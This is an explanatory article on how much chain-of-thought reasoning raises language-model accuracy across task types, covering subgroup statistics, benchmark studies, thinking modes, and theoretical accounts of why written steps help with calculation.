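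In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Gelman considers a difference between groups that is half the size of the average effect, such as effects of 25 and 15 with an average of 20. The difference has twice the standard error of the average effect and is half as large, so detecting it equally reliably takes 4² = 16 times the sample. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting this difference. When the difference is detected, the estimate is on average more than three times its true size. Testing more subgroups increases the risk of false or inflated findings.

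The largest differences between tasks take less data to detect. If the effect is 40 points in one group and zero in the other, the difference is twice the average effect, and detecting it takes no more data than detecting the average. The gains of about 60 points on GSM8K and 3 points on MMLU are close to this case. Small samples are a much bigger problem for claims about small differences, such as that reasoning helps 4 points more on one kind of reading question than on another.

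### Many questions, few tasks

All these formulas treat the questions as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models that take this grouping into account. For DROP, the standard error was 3.05 times as large as the usual formula gives, so the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions translated into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

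Repeated answers to the same question are correlated, so five answers to each of 200 questions are not 1,000 independent observations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half what it should be, a z of 3 should be 1.5. The LSAT's reading questions share passages, which can also make answers correlated. But even if this doubled the standard error of Claude Opus 4's reading gain, the difference between the sections would still have a z of about 2.2.

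Claims about kinds of task raise the same problem on a larger scale. To say that reasoning helps more on symbolic tasks than on others is to generalise to tasks outside the experiment, and for that purpose each benchmark is a cluster. If an experimenter tests T tasks of one kind with m questions each, the variance of the average effect for that kind is

V(tasks)/T + V(questions)/(T × m),

where V(tasks) is the variance of the true effect from task to task and V(questions) is the variance of the paired differences within a task. Suppose the effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and between questions with a standard deviation of 50. Five tasks with 100 questions each give a standard error of 5 points. Raising this to 10,000 questions per task only lowers the standard error to 4.5. Spreading the original 500 questions over 20 tasks lowers it to 3.2.

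The comparison of GSM8K and MATH with MMLU and ARC-Challenge uses thousands of questions but only four tasks. Four tasks can be split into a "mathematics" pair and an "other" pair in six ways, so the two largest gains would both land in the mathematics pair by chance one time in six, or one in three if a difference in either direction counts. With four tasks of each kind there are 70 ways, and the four largest gains would all land in the same group with a probability of 2/70, or about 3%. This calculation ignores the size of the gap. A 57-point gap is hard to dismiss, but two benchmarks are very few to support a claim about how much reasoning helps with mathematics in general.

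Medical researchers make the same kind of comparison between groups of whole trials. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) works through ten invented trials of a blood-pressure drug, four with a low dose and six with a high dose. The statistic Q measures how much the trials' results vary beyond chance. Q is 18.23 across all ten trials, and the Q values within the two groups add up to 4.63, which leaves 13.60 for the difference between the groups (p = .0002). This calculation assumes that all trials in a group share one true effect. The paper notes that a model that lets the effect vary may be more suitable when trials differ, as benchmarks usually do.

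Godolphin and colleagues also warn that the high-dose trials may differ from the low-dose ones in some other way that explains the result. The same caution applies to benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH require free-form answers, whereas MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple choice, so nobody could separate the effect of the subject from that of the answer format using only these four benchmarks.

### Questions chosen because the model failed them

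Reasoning can appear to help on the questions a model gets wrong without it, even when it has no effect. Suppose that the model has a 50% chance of answering each question in a benchmark correctly, independently in each run, with or without reasoning. If an experimenter selects the questions that the model failed without reasoning, its score on them without reasoning is 0% because of that selection. With reasoning, the model gets about half of them right, an apparent gain of 50 points. On the questions that the model had answered correctly without reasoning, the score appears to fall by 50 points with reasoning.

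Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A group of questions chosen because the model failed them includes some on which it was unlucky, and that bad luck does not carry over to the next run. The coin-flip benchmark is an extreme case, but more realistic questions have the same problem. If the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, its average chance on those it failed once is one in three, so its score on them will appear to rise by 33 points even if reasoning has no effect. A benchmark built from questions that a model failed by direct answering has the same problem if the experimenter reuses those failures as the comparison.

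*Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) examines a less obvious version, in which researchers group people by predicted results instead of actual ones. Policymakers often want to know whether a programme helps the people who would have done worst without it. Researchers typically take the experiment's control group, which did not receive the programme, and fit a formula that predicts people's outcomes from their characteristics. They then divide everyone by predicted outcome and compare treated and untreated people within each group. This can produce substantial biases, because a control participant who did badly by chance lowers the formula's predictions for similar people, and so is more likely to end up in the low group. The low group's untreated members therefore look worse than they should, and the programme's effect on that group looks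 too large.

The equivalent mistake with language models would be to use a model's direct answers to fit a formula that predicts difficulty from features such as a question's length and topic, and then use the same answers to measure the effect of reasoning. In a trial, researchers can avoid this by predicting each person's outcome from a formula fitted to other people. With a language model, they can more easily avoid it by running direct answering more than once, using one set of runs to sort the questions by difficulty and a separate set to measure the score without reasoning. In the coin-flip benchmark, the model scores 50% on the questions it failed in the first run, both in the second run and with reasoning, so the gain is zero.

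### Little room near the top

A difference between two tasks can also come from the units of measurement, even with perfect data. Percentages run out at 100, so a model that is already at 95% can gain at most 5 points. One common way to allow for this is to use log-odds. The odds of a right answer are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Suppose reasoning adds exactly 1 to the log-odds on two tasks:

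| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without reasoning | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy with reasoning | 73% | 96% |
| Gain in points | 23 | 6 |
| Share of errors removed | 46% | 61% |
| Gain in log-odds | 1 | 1 |

Three descriptions of the same results are correct: reasoning helps more on task A when measured in percentage points, more on task B when measured by the share of errors removed, and equally on both when measured in log-odds.

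The same problem arises in medical research. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (White and Elbourne, 2005) discusses a British trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. Among infants whose doctors strongly suspected a problem, the scans reduced the share who received treatment from 97% to 68%. Among those under moderate suspicion, the share fell from 32% to 28%. The effects in the two groups differed significantly when measured in percentage points or in odds (p < .001), but not when measured by the ratio of the two shares (p = .14).

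The ceiling matters for the LSAT results too. With thinking off, Claude Opus 4 got only 10 of the 404 reading questions wrong. Even if thinking had corrected all 10 and spoiled none, reading would have gained 2.5 points, less than the 3.9 points gained in logical reasoning. On the log-odds scale, thinking added about 1.1 in logical reasoning and 0.1 in reading. The difference between the sections has a z of about 2.4 on this scale, compared with 3.2 in points, though the 2.4 is rough because there were so few errors. This is evidence of a real difference for this model, but it is weaker than the comparison in points suggests.

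White and Elbourne advise researchers to choose the scale before they see the data, and to pick the one on which they expect the groups to be most alike. The choice may also depend on the purpose. The gain in points is useful for deciding where to pay for reasoning, because it shows how many extra right answers reasoning gives per 100 questions. Testing whether written steps help more with logic than with reading requires a scale on which a task does not score lower just because it is easy.

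Some differences do not depend on the choice of scale. If reasoning raises accuracy on one task and lowers it or leaves it unchanged on another, the effects differ on every scale, because the direction or absence of an effect is the same in percentage points, ratios and log-odds.

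## On which tasks does reasoning raise accuracy?

Sprague and colleagues (2024) made what is still the broadest comparison of how much reasoning raises accuracy on different tasks. They pooled other researchers' published results and then ran their own experiments. In both, the gains were largest in mathematics and other symbolic tasks and small almost everywhere else. Their models were prompted to reason. Later studies of reasoning-trained models and thinking modes have found much the same ranking of tasks, but some have also found sizeable gains outside mathematics.

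### A survey of 110 papers

Sprague and colleagues started with all 4,642 papers from the 2024 machine learning conference ICLR and the 2024 language processing conferences EACL and NAACL. They used a program to select the 516 papers that mentioned chain of thought at least twice, then manually narrowed these to 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answering on the same model and data set. These papers supplied 1,218 comparisons on 264 data sets. The survey excluded models trained on chains of thought, models with external tools, and methods that call the model several times.

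The researchers sorted the tasks into 14 categories by their descriptions, without looking at the scores. A chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a graph, 12.3 points in mathematics, and 6.9 in logical reasoning. Average accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.9% across these three categories, and from 56.1% to 56.8% across the other categories.

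The survey may overstate the gains a little. When a paper tried several prompts, the survey used the best result in each condition. Papers about chain of thought probably try more prompts for it than for direct answering, and the best of many results is inflated more by chance. This bias could explain the difference between categories only if it affected mathematics and logic papers much more than the rest.

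Some tasks outside the three leading categories also gained a lot. Sprague and colleagues argue that many of these tasks contain hidden symbolic work. One task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems, requires counting steps to find where a series of movements ends. The "moral scenarios" questions in MMLU require two separate judgements and then a choice of the option that combines them. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers looked for them after seeing which tasks had gained, and they did not search tasks with small gains in the same way. They found no such explanation for the gains on CommitmentBank, which tests judgements about what a speaker is committed to believing, or on a task in which models state their confidence.

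### Fourteen models on twenty data sets

For their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models on 20 data sets. The averages across models were:

| Kind of task | Examples | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | Formal logic, BIG-Bench Hard | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, ARC | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
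| Soft reasoning | LSAT questions, murder mysteries | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

A chain of thought helped most in mathematics, even after accounting for mathematics having the most room to improve. It removed 36% of the errors in mathematics, 20% in symbolic tasks, 16% in knowledge, 5% in soft reasoning and 4% in commonsense. The order is the same when the gains are measured in log-odds.

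The paper reports that reasoning raised accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 52 points across the 14 models. The largest gain was 66.9 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 18.5% to 85.4%. On CommonsenseQA, average accuracy fell by about 1 point.

Results differed little among four common ways of asking for reasoning, tested on seven data sets with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding worked examples to the prompt rarely changed which data sets gained accuracy from reasoning. The exception was a task in which the model assigns people to jobs, from MuSR, a set of long stories with questions. On this task, a chain of thought lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 55.2% to 48.8% without examples, but raised it from 54.4% to 90.0% with an example.

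Several category averages combine very different results. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, gained about 10 points and accounted for three-fifths of the knowledge category's gain. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-4o Mini scored 10.7 points higher with reasoning, but the scoring program could not find an answer in 10% of its direct replies and found one in all of its replies with reasoning. If the program counted the replies in which it found no answer as wrong, they could account for nearly the whole gain.

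Chain of thought raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by only 0.1 points, even though GPQA is in the mathematical category. All 14 models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, with or without a chain of thought. The models may not have been tested properly, because *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) recorded 49.9% on GPQA for direct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, while Sprague and colleagues recorded 25.9% for the closely related Llama 3.1 70B. DeepSeek-V3.1 also did much better on the hardest part of GPQA when it reasoned than when it had to answer immediately. The near-zero gain from 2024 is therefore weak evidence that reasoning does not help with such questions.

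A chain of thought raised the models' average accuracy on the LSAT's logic games only from 26% to 28%. They could hardly do the task at all, since guessing among the five options would give 20%. In one game, the task is to find a schedule of student reports that satisfies a list of conditions, such as that George can report only on Tuesday. Sprague and colleagues classified all their LSAT questions as soft reasoning, but the logic games fit their own definition of symbolic reasoning because the conditions translate easily into formal logic.

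### Which of the small gains are real?

The researchers also tested whether the gains in the knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense categories were statistically significant. They made 182 comparisons (14 models on 13 data sets), so they divided the usual threshold of .05 by 182, to .00027, to keep the chance of even one false positive low.

Fifty-nine of the 182 comparisons passed, including 26 of the 28 on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Another 10 were on StrategyQA, 6 were on MuSR, and the remaining 17 were spread over the other data sets.

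StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Sprague and colleagues were not surprised that reasoning raised accuracy on it, because its designers chose questions that call for several steps. But the benefit went mostly to weaker models. With reasoning, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 66.1%, while GPT-4o's fell from 85.5% to 84.5%. GPT-4o gained more on MuSR's murder mysteries, rising from 70.8% to 87.6%, while Mistral 7B rose from 55.6% to 62.8%. Sprague and colleagues call MuSR semi-symbolic because the murderer is the suspect with a motive, a means and an opportunity, but the model needs common sense to find these in the story.

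Such a strict threshold misses many real effects. If reasoning changes whether the answer is right on 30% of the questions in a 750-question data set, the standard error of the gain is about 2 points, and the gain must exceed about 7 points to pass. The 123 comparisons that failed therefore do not show that reasoning had no effect. The category averages are better evidence that the effects were small, though the average gain of 0.9 points in commonsense combines gains of about 4 points on StrategyQA with losses elsewhere.

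### The equals sign

MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain questions from many subjects, so Sprague and colleagues looked for a feature that would identify the questions on which reasoning helps. They trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and chains of thought, but found that checking for an equals sign in the question or the model's output worked just as well. Reasoning tended to help when an equals sign appeared, and they report that these questions accounted for "as much as 95%" of the gain on MMLU.

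That figure is close to the top of a wide range. Questions with an equals sign supplied 94.0% of the gain on MMLU for Llama 3.1 70B, though its total gain was only 1.9 points, and 9.8% for Llama 2 7B. The paper lists 100% for Qwen 2 7B because reasoning lowered its score on the remaining questions. Across all 14 models combined, questions with an equals sign supplied 57% of the gain on MMLU and 89% of the gain on MMLU-Pro.

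Questions with an equals sign make up only 10.3% of MMLU and about 42% of MMLU-Pro, so the gain from reasoning on each benchmark is heavily concentrated in a minority of questions. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU by 4.2 points, of which 2.4 came from questions with an equals sign. Its accuracy therefore rose by about 23 points on those questions (2.4/0.103) and by about 2 points on the rest (1.8/0.897).

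These figures describe the two groups of questions correctly, but the split can mislead because an equals sign in the model's output is not a pre-treatment feature.

Suppose a test has 100 word problems of the same kind and difficulty, none containing an equals sign. A model answering directly gets 40% right. When it reasons, it writes an equation for 50 of the problems and gets 80% of those right. On the other 50 it rambles without writing an equation and gets 40% right. Splitting the problems by whether the response contains an equals sign shows a gain of 40 points in one group and none in the other. The groups differ in how well the model reasoned, not in how well the problems suit reasoning, since all 100 are alike and the model might write equations for a different 50 on another run.

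Sprague and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so repeating the experiment with the same model and prompt would probably change their groups little. But the groups differ between models. On the same MMLU-Pro questions, the share in the equals-sign group ranged from 35.2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 44.1% for GPT-4o.

The equals-sign analysis also dropped questions for which a reply had no final answer, which again depends on what the model wrote. Llama 3.1 8B gained 6.8 points on MMLU-Pro in the main results, from 38.0% to 44.8%, but 12.4 points in the equals-sign analysis. The scoring program had found no answer in 13.1% of this model's replies with reasoning and 1.0% of its direct replies, so dropping these questions removed many of the cases in which reasoning failed.

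### Splitting on the question alone

A split by whether the question itself contains an equals sign would avoid this problem. It would show a real CATE for each group, and anyone could use it to decide, before the model writes anything, whether to turn reasoning on. Sprague and colleagues do not report this split. They tried several kinds of classifier and found that the ones that could also read the chain of thought worked best.

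Splitting problems by whether the question alone contains an equals sign would probably show a weaker contrast, because many calculations contain no equals sign until someone starts solving them. In one of the paper's examples, Courtney counted 48 people, which was 20% too many, and the solver must work out the true number. This problem would fall in the group without an equals sign, and problems like it would raise that group's gain from reasoning. A large remaining contrast would show that a question's wording predicts the effect of reasoning, while a small one could mean either that symbolic work matters less than it seems or that an equals sign in the question is a poor indicator of such work.

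MMLU's subject labels were also fixed before the models answered, so results by subject support the claim about mathematics better than the equals signs do. With a chain of thought, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46.8% to 88.4% on the 378 questions in elementary mathematics, and from 39.6% to 71.5% on the 270 in high-school mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 44.5% to 68.3% in mathematics and from 44.0% to 67.8% in business, where Sprague and colleagues found that many questions involve calculation.

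However, the paper lists only the three subjects in which reasoning removed the largest share of errors, and results selected for being large are more likely to be partly due to luck. Medical genetics ranked second for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, with 57% of errors removed. That subject has 100 questions, so the improvement from 93% to 97% is a net gain of four correct answers.

### Thinking modes on easy and hard questions

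The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares newer models with their thinking modes on and off. One part of the benchmark has 1,327 simple questions on general subjects, from history to veterinary medicine, and 133 easy problems from MATH. The other has hard reasoning problems, including mazes, chess-knight puzzles, arithmetic on binary numbers, letter counting and competition mathematics.

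| Model | Simple, thinking off | Simple, thinking on | Hard, thinking off | Hard, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% | 97.9% | 14.9% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 32.1% | 58.3% |

The contrast fits the symbolic pattern, since all 11 kinds of puzzle in the hard part have formal rules. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Aggarwal and colleagues chose both parts by how models had performed. They kept a simple general question only if Llama 4 Maverick gave the reference answer eight times out of eight. For the hard part, they started with 100 kinds of puzzle and four mathematics benchmarks, and kept those on which a small Qwen3 model with thinking beat a much larger one without it by a clear margin. The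 Qwen3 models' gains on these tasks therefore partly reflect the selection.

With thinking on, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 26 points on the hard problems. This is stronger evidence than Qwen3-235B's 37-point gain, because Claude Sonnet 4 played no part in selecting the tasks, while Qwen3-235B was the larger of the two models used to select them. The benchmark cannot show that reasoning helps *only* on symbolic tasks, because the pool of 100 puzzles came from a collection that programs can generate and check, and so included few if any non-symbolic tasks. Even with thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an average of 2,229 tokens on the hard problems, compared with 14,035 with thinking on, so these gains measure the value of longer reasoning.

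Mathematics gained more from thinking even on the simple questions, which allow a better comparison between subjects because accuracy without thinking is about the same in each. On the general questions, thinking changed the accuracy of the four Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters by −0.1 to +0.9 points. The overall scores weight the general and mathematical questions equally, which implies that the same four models gained about 3 points on the simple mathematics. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from about 95% to 96% on the general questions and from about 96% to nearly 100% on the mathematics.

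These results provide little evidence about whether reasoning improves factual recall. The general questions include plain facts, such as which pop star is known for the song "Thank U, Next", and thinking hardly changed the scores on them. But the models already knew nearly all the answers, which left little room for a gain. A proper test of recall would use facts that the model often misses when it answers directly and exclude questions that need calculation. The closest result from Sprague and colleagues is GPT-4o's gain of about 2 points on the MMLU questions without an equals sign, though many of those require more than recall.

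### One teacher, two kinds of training

The comparison of GSM8K and MATH with MMLU and ARC-Challenge could not separate the effect of subject from that of answer format. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, varied the two separately. They had a large model, Qwen3-235B, answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. They then trained one set of smaller models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the answers with reasoning and another set on the answers without it.

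The researchers tested them on three benchmarks for each combination of subject and format. The "general" benchmarks include reading tests, commonsense questions and instruction following. After training on general-purpose prompts, the reasoning models differed from the ordinary ones by this many points:

| Kind of task | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
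| Mathematics, multiple choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |

At 14 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy more in mathematics than on general tasks, by 13 points more on open-ended questions and about 7 points more on multiple choice. Answer format does not fully explain this difference, since mathematics gained more in both formats. The gain on general tasks was the same in either format, while the gain in mathematics was about 6 points larger on open-ended questions. Among the smallest models, however, general open-ended tasks gained the most.

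Boizard and colleagues conclude that a task's format predicts the value of reasoning better than its subject does, but they are asking whether reasoning is worth the computation, rather than where it raises accuracy. Their reasoning models wrote about 7 times as much text as ordinary models on open-ended tasks and 10 to 15 times as much on multiple choice. The same gain in accuracy therefore takes more computation on multiple-choice questions, where a larger model with ordinary training was usually more efficient.

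The gain of 8 points on general tasks is much larger than the gain Sprague and colleagues found outside mathematics and logic. Some of it may come from better training answers. Boizard and colleagues say that only the format of the training answers varied, but the answers generated with reasoning on may also have been correct more often. The teacher, Qwen3-235B, scored 18.9% on Aggarwal and colleagues' hard problems with thinking off and 55.5% with it on.

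The subject matter of the training also affected where reasoning helped. When Boizard and colleagues trained on mathematical prompts instead, the reasoning model with 3 billion parameters scored 12.0 points higher than the ordinary one on open-ended mathematics but 11.2 points lower on open-ended general tasks. With 14 billion parameters, the loss on general tasks was 1.6 points. When a small model learns to reason only from mathematics, the effect of reasoning can therefore differ more between mathematics and other subjects than it does after broader training.

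### Asking a reasoning model to reason

Prompting for a chain of thought now improves answers less than it did in 2022. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that it modestly improved the average performance of models without reasoning training but made their answers more variable. Reasoning-trained models improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer to answer.

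A reasoning-trained model reasons whether or not the prompt asks it to, so the experiment measures the effect of asking for more reasoning rather than the benefit of reasoning itself. Aggarwal and colleagues found the same with Qwen3 models whose thinking was already on. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" changed their average accuracy on the hard problems from 43.1% to 43.2%, while turning thinking on raised the accuracy of individual models by 22 to 38 points.

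An instruction can also change a model's answer without any reasoning before it. Sin and colleagues told models to state the answer first and justify it afterwards, so the justification could not affect the answer. Accuracy still rose in 84.6% of the 117 combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, though, accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +2.2 points for their ten open models. The wording of the instruction can therefore account for only a small part of the 52-point average gain that Sprague and colleagues found on that benchmark.

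The prompt's wording matters more where the gains are small. On MMLU-Pro, the instruction to justify the answer afterwards raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 27.5% to 37.2%, a bigger gain than the 6.8 points Sprague and colleagues got from the same model with a chain of thought. But in their test, the model already scored 38.0% when it answered directly. The two teams' direct-answer scores for the same model and benchmark therefore differ by more than 10 points, which is larger than most of the gains reported outside mathematics.

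### Has the pattern held?

Studies that compare task types have consistently found that reasoning raises accuracy most on mathematics and symbolic tasks. This pattern appears in the 110 surveyed papers, in Sprague and colleagues' own runs, and in the larger models that Boizard and colleagues trained. It also appears in the 2026 comparison of three prompted models on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

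Newer models also still need written steps in mathematics. When Sin and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B answer directly, it got 46.7% of GSM8K right, less than the 58.8% that Sprague and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. It got 20.3% on problems from AMC 12, a competition for high-school students. Qwen3.5-27B is an open model of modest size, and the largest commercial models may do better without written steps.

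However, turning on a *thinking mode* can have almost no effect on accuracy on the same mathematics. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, Qwen3-8B did as well on GSM8K with thinking off as with thinking on and a generous token limit, because it could write out short working in its reply. So a few written steps now provide nearly all of the gain on grade-school problems, and longer reasoning adds accuracy mainly on harder problems, such as competition mathematics and puzzles.

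It is less certain that the benefits have spread beyond symbolic tasks. Boizard and colleagues' result suggests that they have. Thinking also helped three large models classify astronomical alerts and, to a lesser extent, improved GPT-5's performance on the LSAT. Aggarwal and colleagues, however, found almost no gain on general questions, though those questions left little room for improvement. The evidence supports a moderate benefit on some demanding non-symbolic tasks but does not yet show which ones.

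Even within logic, the size and direction of the difference can depend on what counts as correct. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 short arguments and scored them by whether their verdicts matched everyday judgement. Reasoning-trained models did very well where everyday judgement agreed with formal logic. Where the two disagreed, ordinary models with a chain of thought often scored higher than reasoning-trained ones, including some built on the same base model. For example, classical logic accepts the argument "2 + 2 does not equal 5, so if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", but most people do not. The reasoning-trained models nearly always accepted arguments of this kind, so they scored close to 0% on them, but would have scored close to 100% if the answer key had been based on formal logic.

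## Why do written steps help most with calculation and logic?

The most common explanation for the large gains in mathematics and logic is that a language model can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token from the lists that the layer below produced for that token and the earlier ones. After the top layer, the model picks its next token. Results only move up the stack, so a direct answer can use at most as many sequential stages of computation as there are layers, however hard the question is.

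Writing removes the limit that a model's number of layers places on sequential computation, because each written token is fed back into the first layer and later tokens can build on it. If a model with 60 layers writes 100 tokens before its answer, the longest possible sequence of layer computations grows from 60 to about 6,000.

### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 4, then 4 and 1. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap writes 5, 5, 4, 1. It needs only the ball's previous position and the latest swap to work out each number.

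A model that answers directly has to work through all four swaps inside its layers. It could save layers by combining the first two swaps into one rearrangement while combining the last two into another, and then combining the results. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so 4 swaps take 2 rounds and 1,000 swaps take 10. But the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps and the number of layers is fixed, so this method fails once the list is long enough. A model that writes its steps can keep going, one swap at a time.

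### What the theorems prove

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, if a standard conjecture holds, no method lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve the puzzle for every number of swaps without written steps. Its version of the puzzle is to find the combined effect of many rearrangements of five objects. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this at every length if it writes out the steps.

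The conjecture is that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using simple logic gates and gates that take a majority vote. The depth of NC¹ circuits can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, much like the number of rounds of combining swaps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the conjecture as widely believed.

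Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities depend on how much it writes:

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most those a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
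| About n | All those that require keeping track of a fixed number of possible states, such as the cup puzzle, and some others |
| A power of n, such as n² | Those a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of n |

For the last two rows, they constructed a transformer that writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. They found no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of tokens would help solve, so a few words of reasoning may add little on a long problem.

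Their constructions use an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, and a slightly unusual way of rescaling the numbers between layers. Two other limits matter more in practice. The theorems prove that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training will find them. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas real models have a fixed maximum, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The theorems therefore cannot show that a model needs written steps for a word problem with four operations.

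Some recent models can solve multi-step calculations without written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and disabled reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 99.8% right, Claude Opus 4.5 45.8%, and Qwen3-235B 11.0%. The researchers forced most of the models to begin their replies with the answer, but could not do this with GPT-5.5. Written steps could hardly raise GPT-5.5's accuracy on these problems, but could greatly improve that of the other two.

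### What small models learn with and without steps

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, tested what training achieves in practice. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. Some models learned to give only the answer to questions that combined facts, and others learned to write intermediate steps first. All of them saw every individual fact, but the training questions covered only 90% of the entities. On questions about the remaining 10%, the models scored as follows:

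| Task | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three values | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three entities by value | 18% | 92% |
| Follow a chain of two relations | 0% | 100% |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

Steps helped most with following a chain, which fits the serial explanation. But two lookups should fit within 12 layers, so the model without steps probably failed because it had not learned a general method, not because it ran out of layers. On the task with two conditions, the intermediate steps the model had learned to write were 93% correct but left out the hardest part of the work, and its answer was almost always wrong.

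### Setting up a problem and working it out

To solve a word problem, a model has to set it up and then work it out. Sprague and colleagues tested which of these steps accounts for the gain from a chain of thought, using GSM8K, a version of it with larger numbers, and two sets of logic problems. The model first wrote a plan, which was a Python program for mathematics or a list of formulas for logic. In one problem, Courtney counts 48 people, which is 20% too high. A plan could define the true number as 48/1.2 without giving the result, 40.

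The researchers compared direct answering and ordinary chain of thought with three ways of using the plan: the model answered straight after the plan, the model worked through the plan step by step, or a separate program (a Python interpreter or a theorem prover) carried out the plan.

For many models and data sets, writing a plan and then answering immediately did not produce most of the gain. The model usually also had to work through the steps to do well. The separate program did better still in most cases, even though when it could not run a plan, the researchers gave no credit on mathematics questions and used a random guess on multiple-choice questions.

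This fits the serial explanation, because a model that writes a plan and then answers immediately still has to do all the calculations in one pass through its layers. But a plan is itself written reasoning, so the experiment does not show that models could set up the problems without writing.

Asking for a plan first also led to only a mild improvement on BiGGen Bench, whose tasks call for longer, free-form replies. Models can already work things out within a long reply, so a plan may have added less.

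### Replacing the steps with dots

The gain might also come from the extra computation that a longer reply involves. To test this, researchers replace the reasoning with filler, such as dots or a count from 1 to 100. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute, so the model can do more work in parallel. But the filler tokens are the same whatever the model has computed, so they cannot carry an intermediate result back to the first layer, and the model cannot perform a longer sequence of operations.

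Filler did not help most of the models that researchers tested in 2023. Lanham and colleagues found no gain from dots, and *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* found none from other kinds of filler in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, though GPT-4 improved on some tasks. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers trained to use filler could do as well with it as with a chain of thought on certain tasks.

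Some newer models benefit from filler tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 mostly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45% right, or 51% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem. When it could reason before answering, it got 91% right, so the filler provided about 6 of the roughly 45 points that reasoning added. On generated arithmetic problems, adding the numbers 1 to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 47% to 59%, but did not clearly help GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and several other models.

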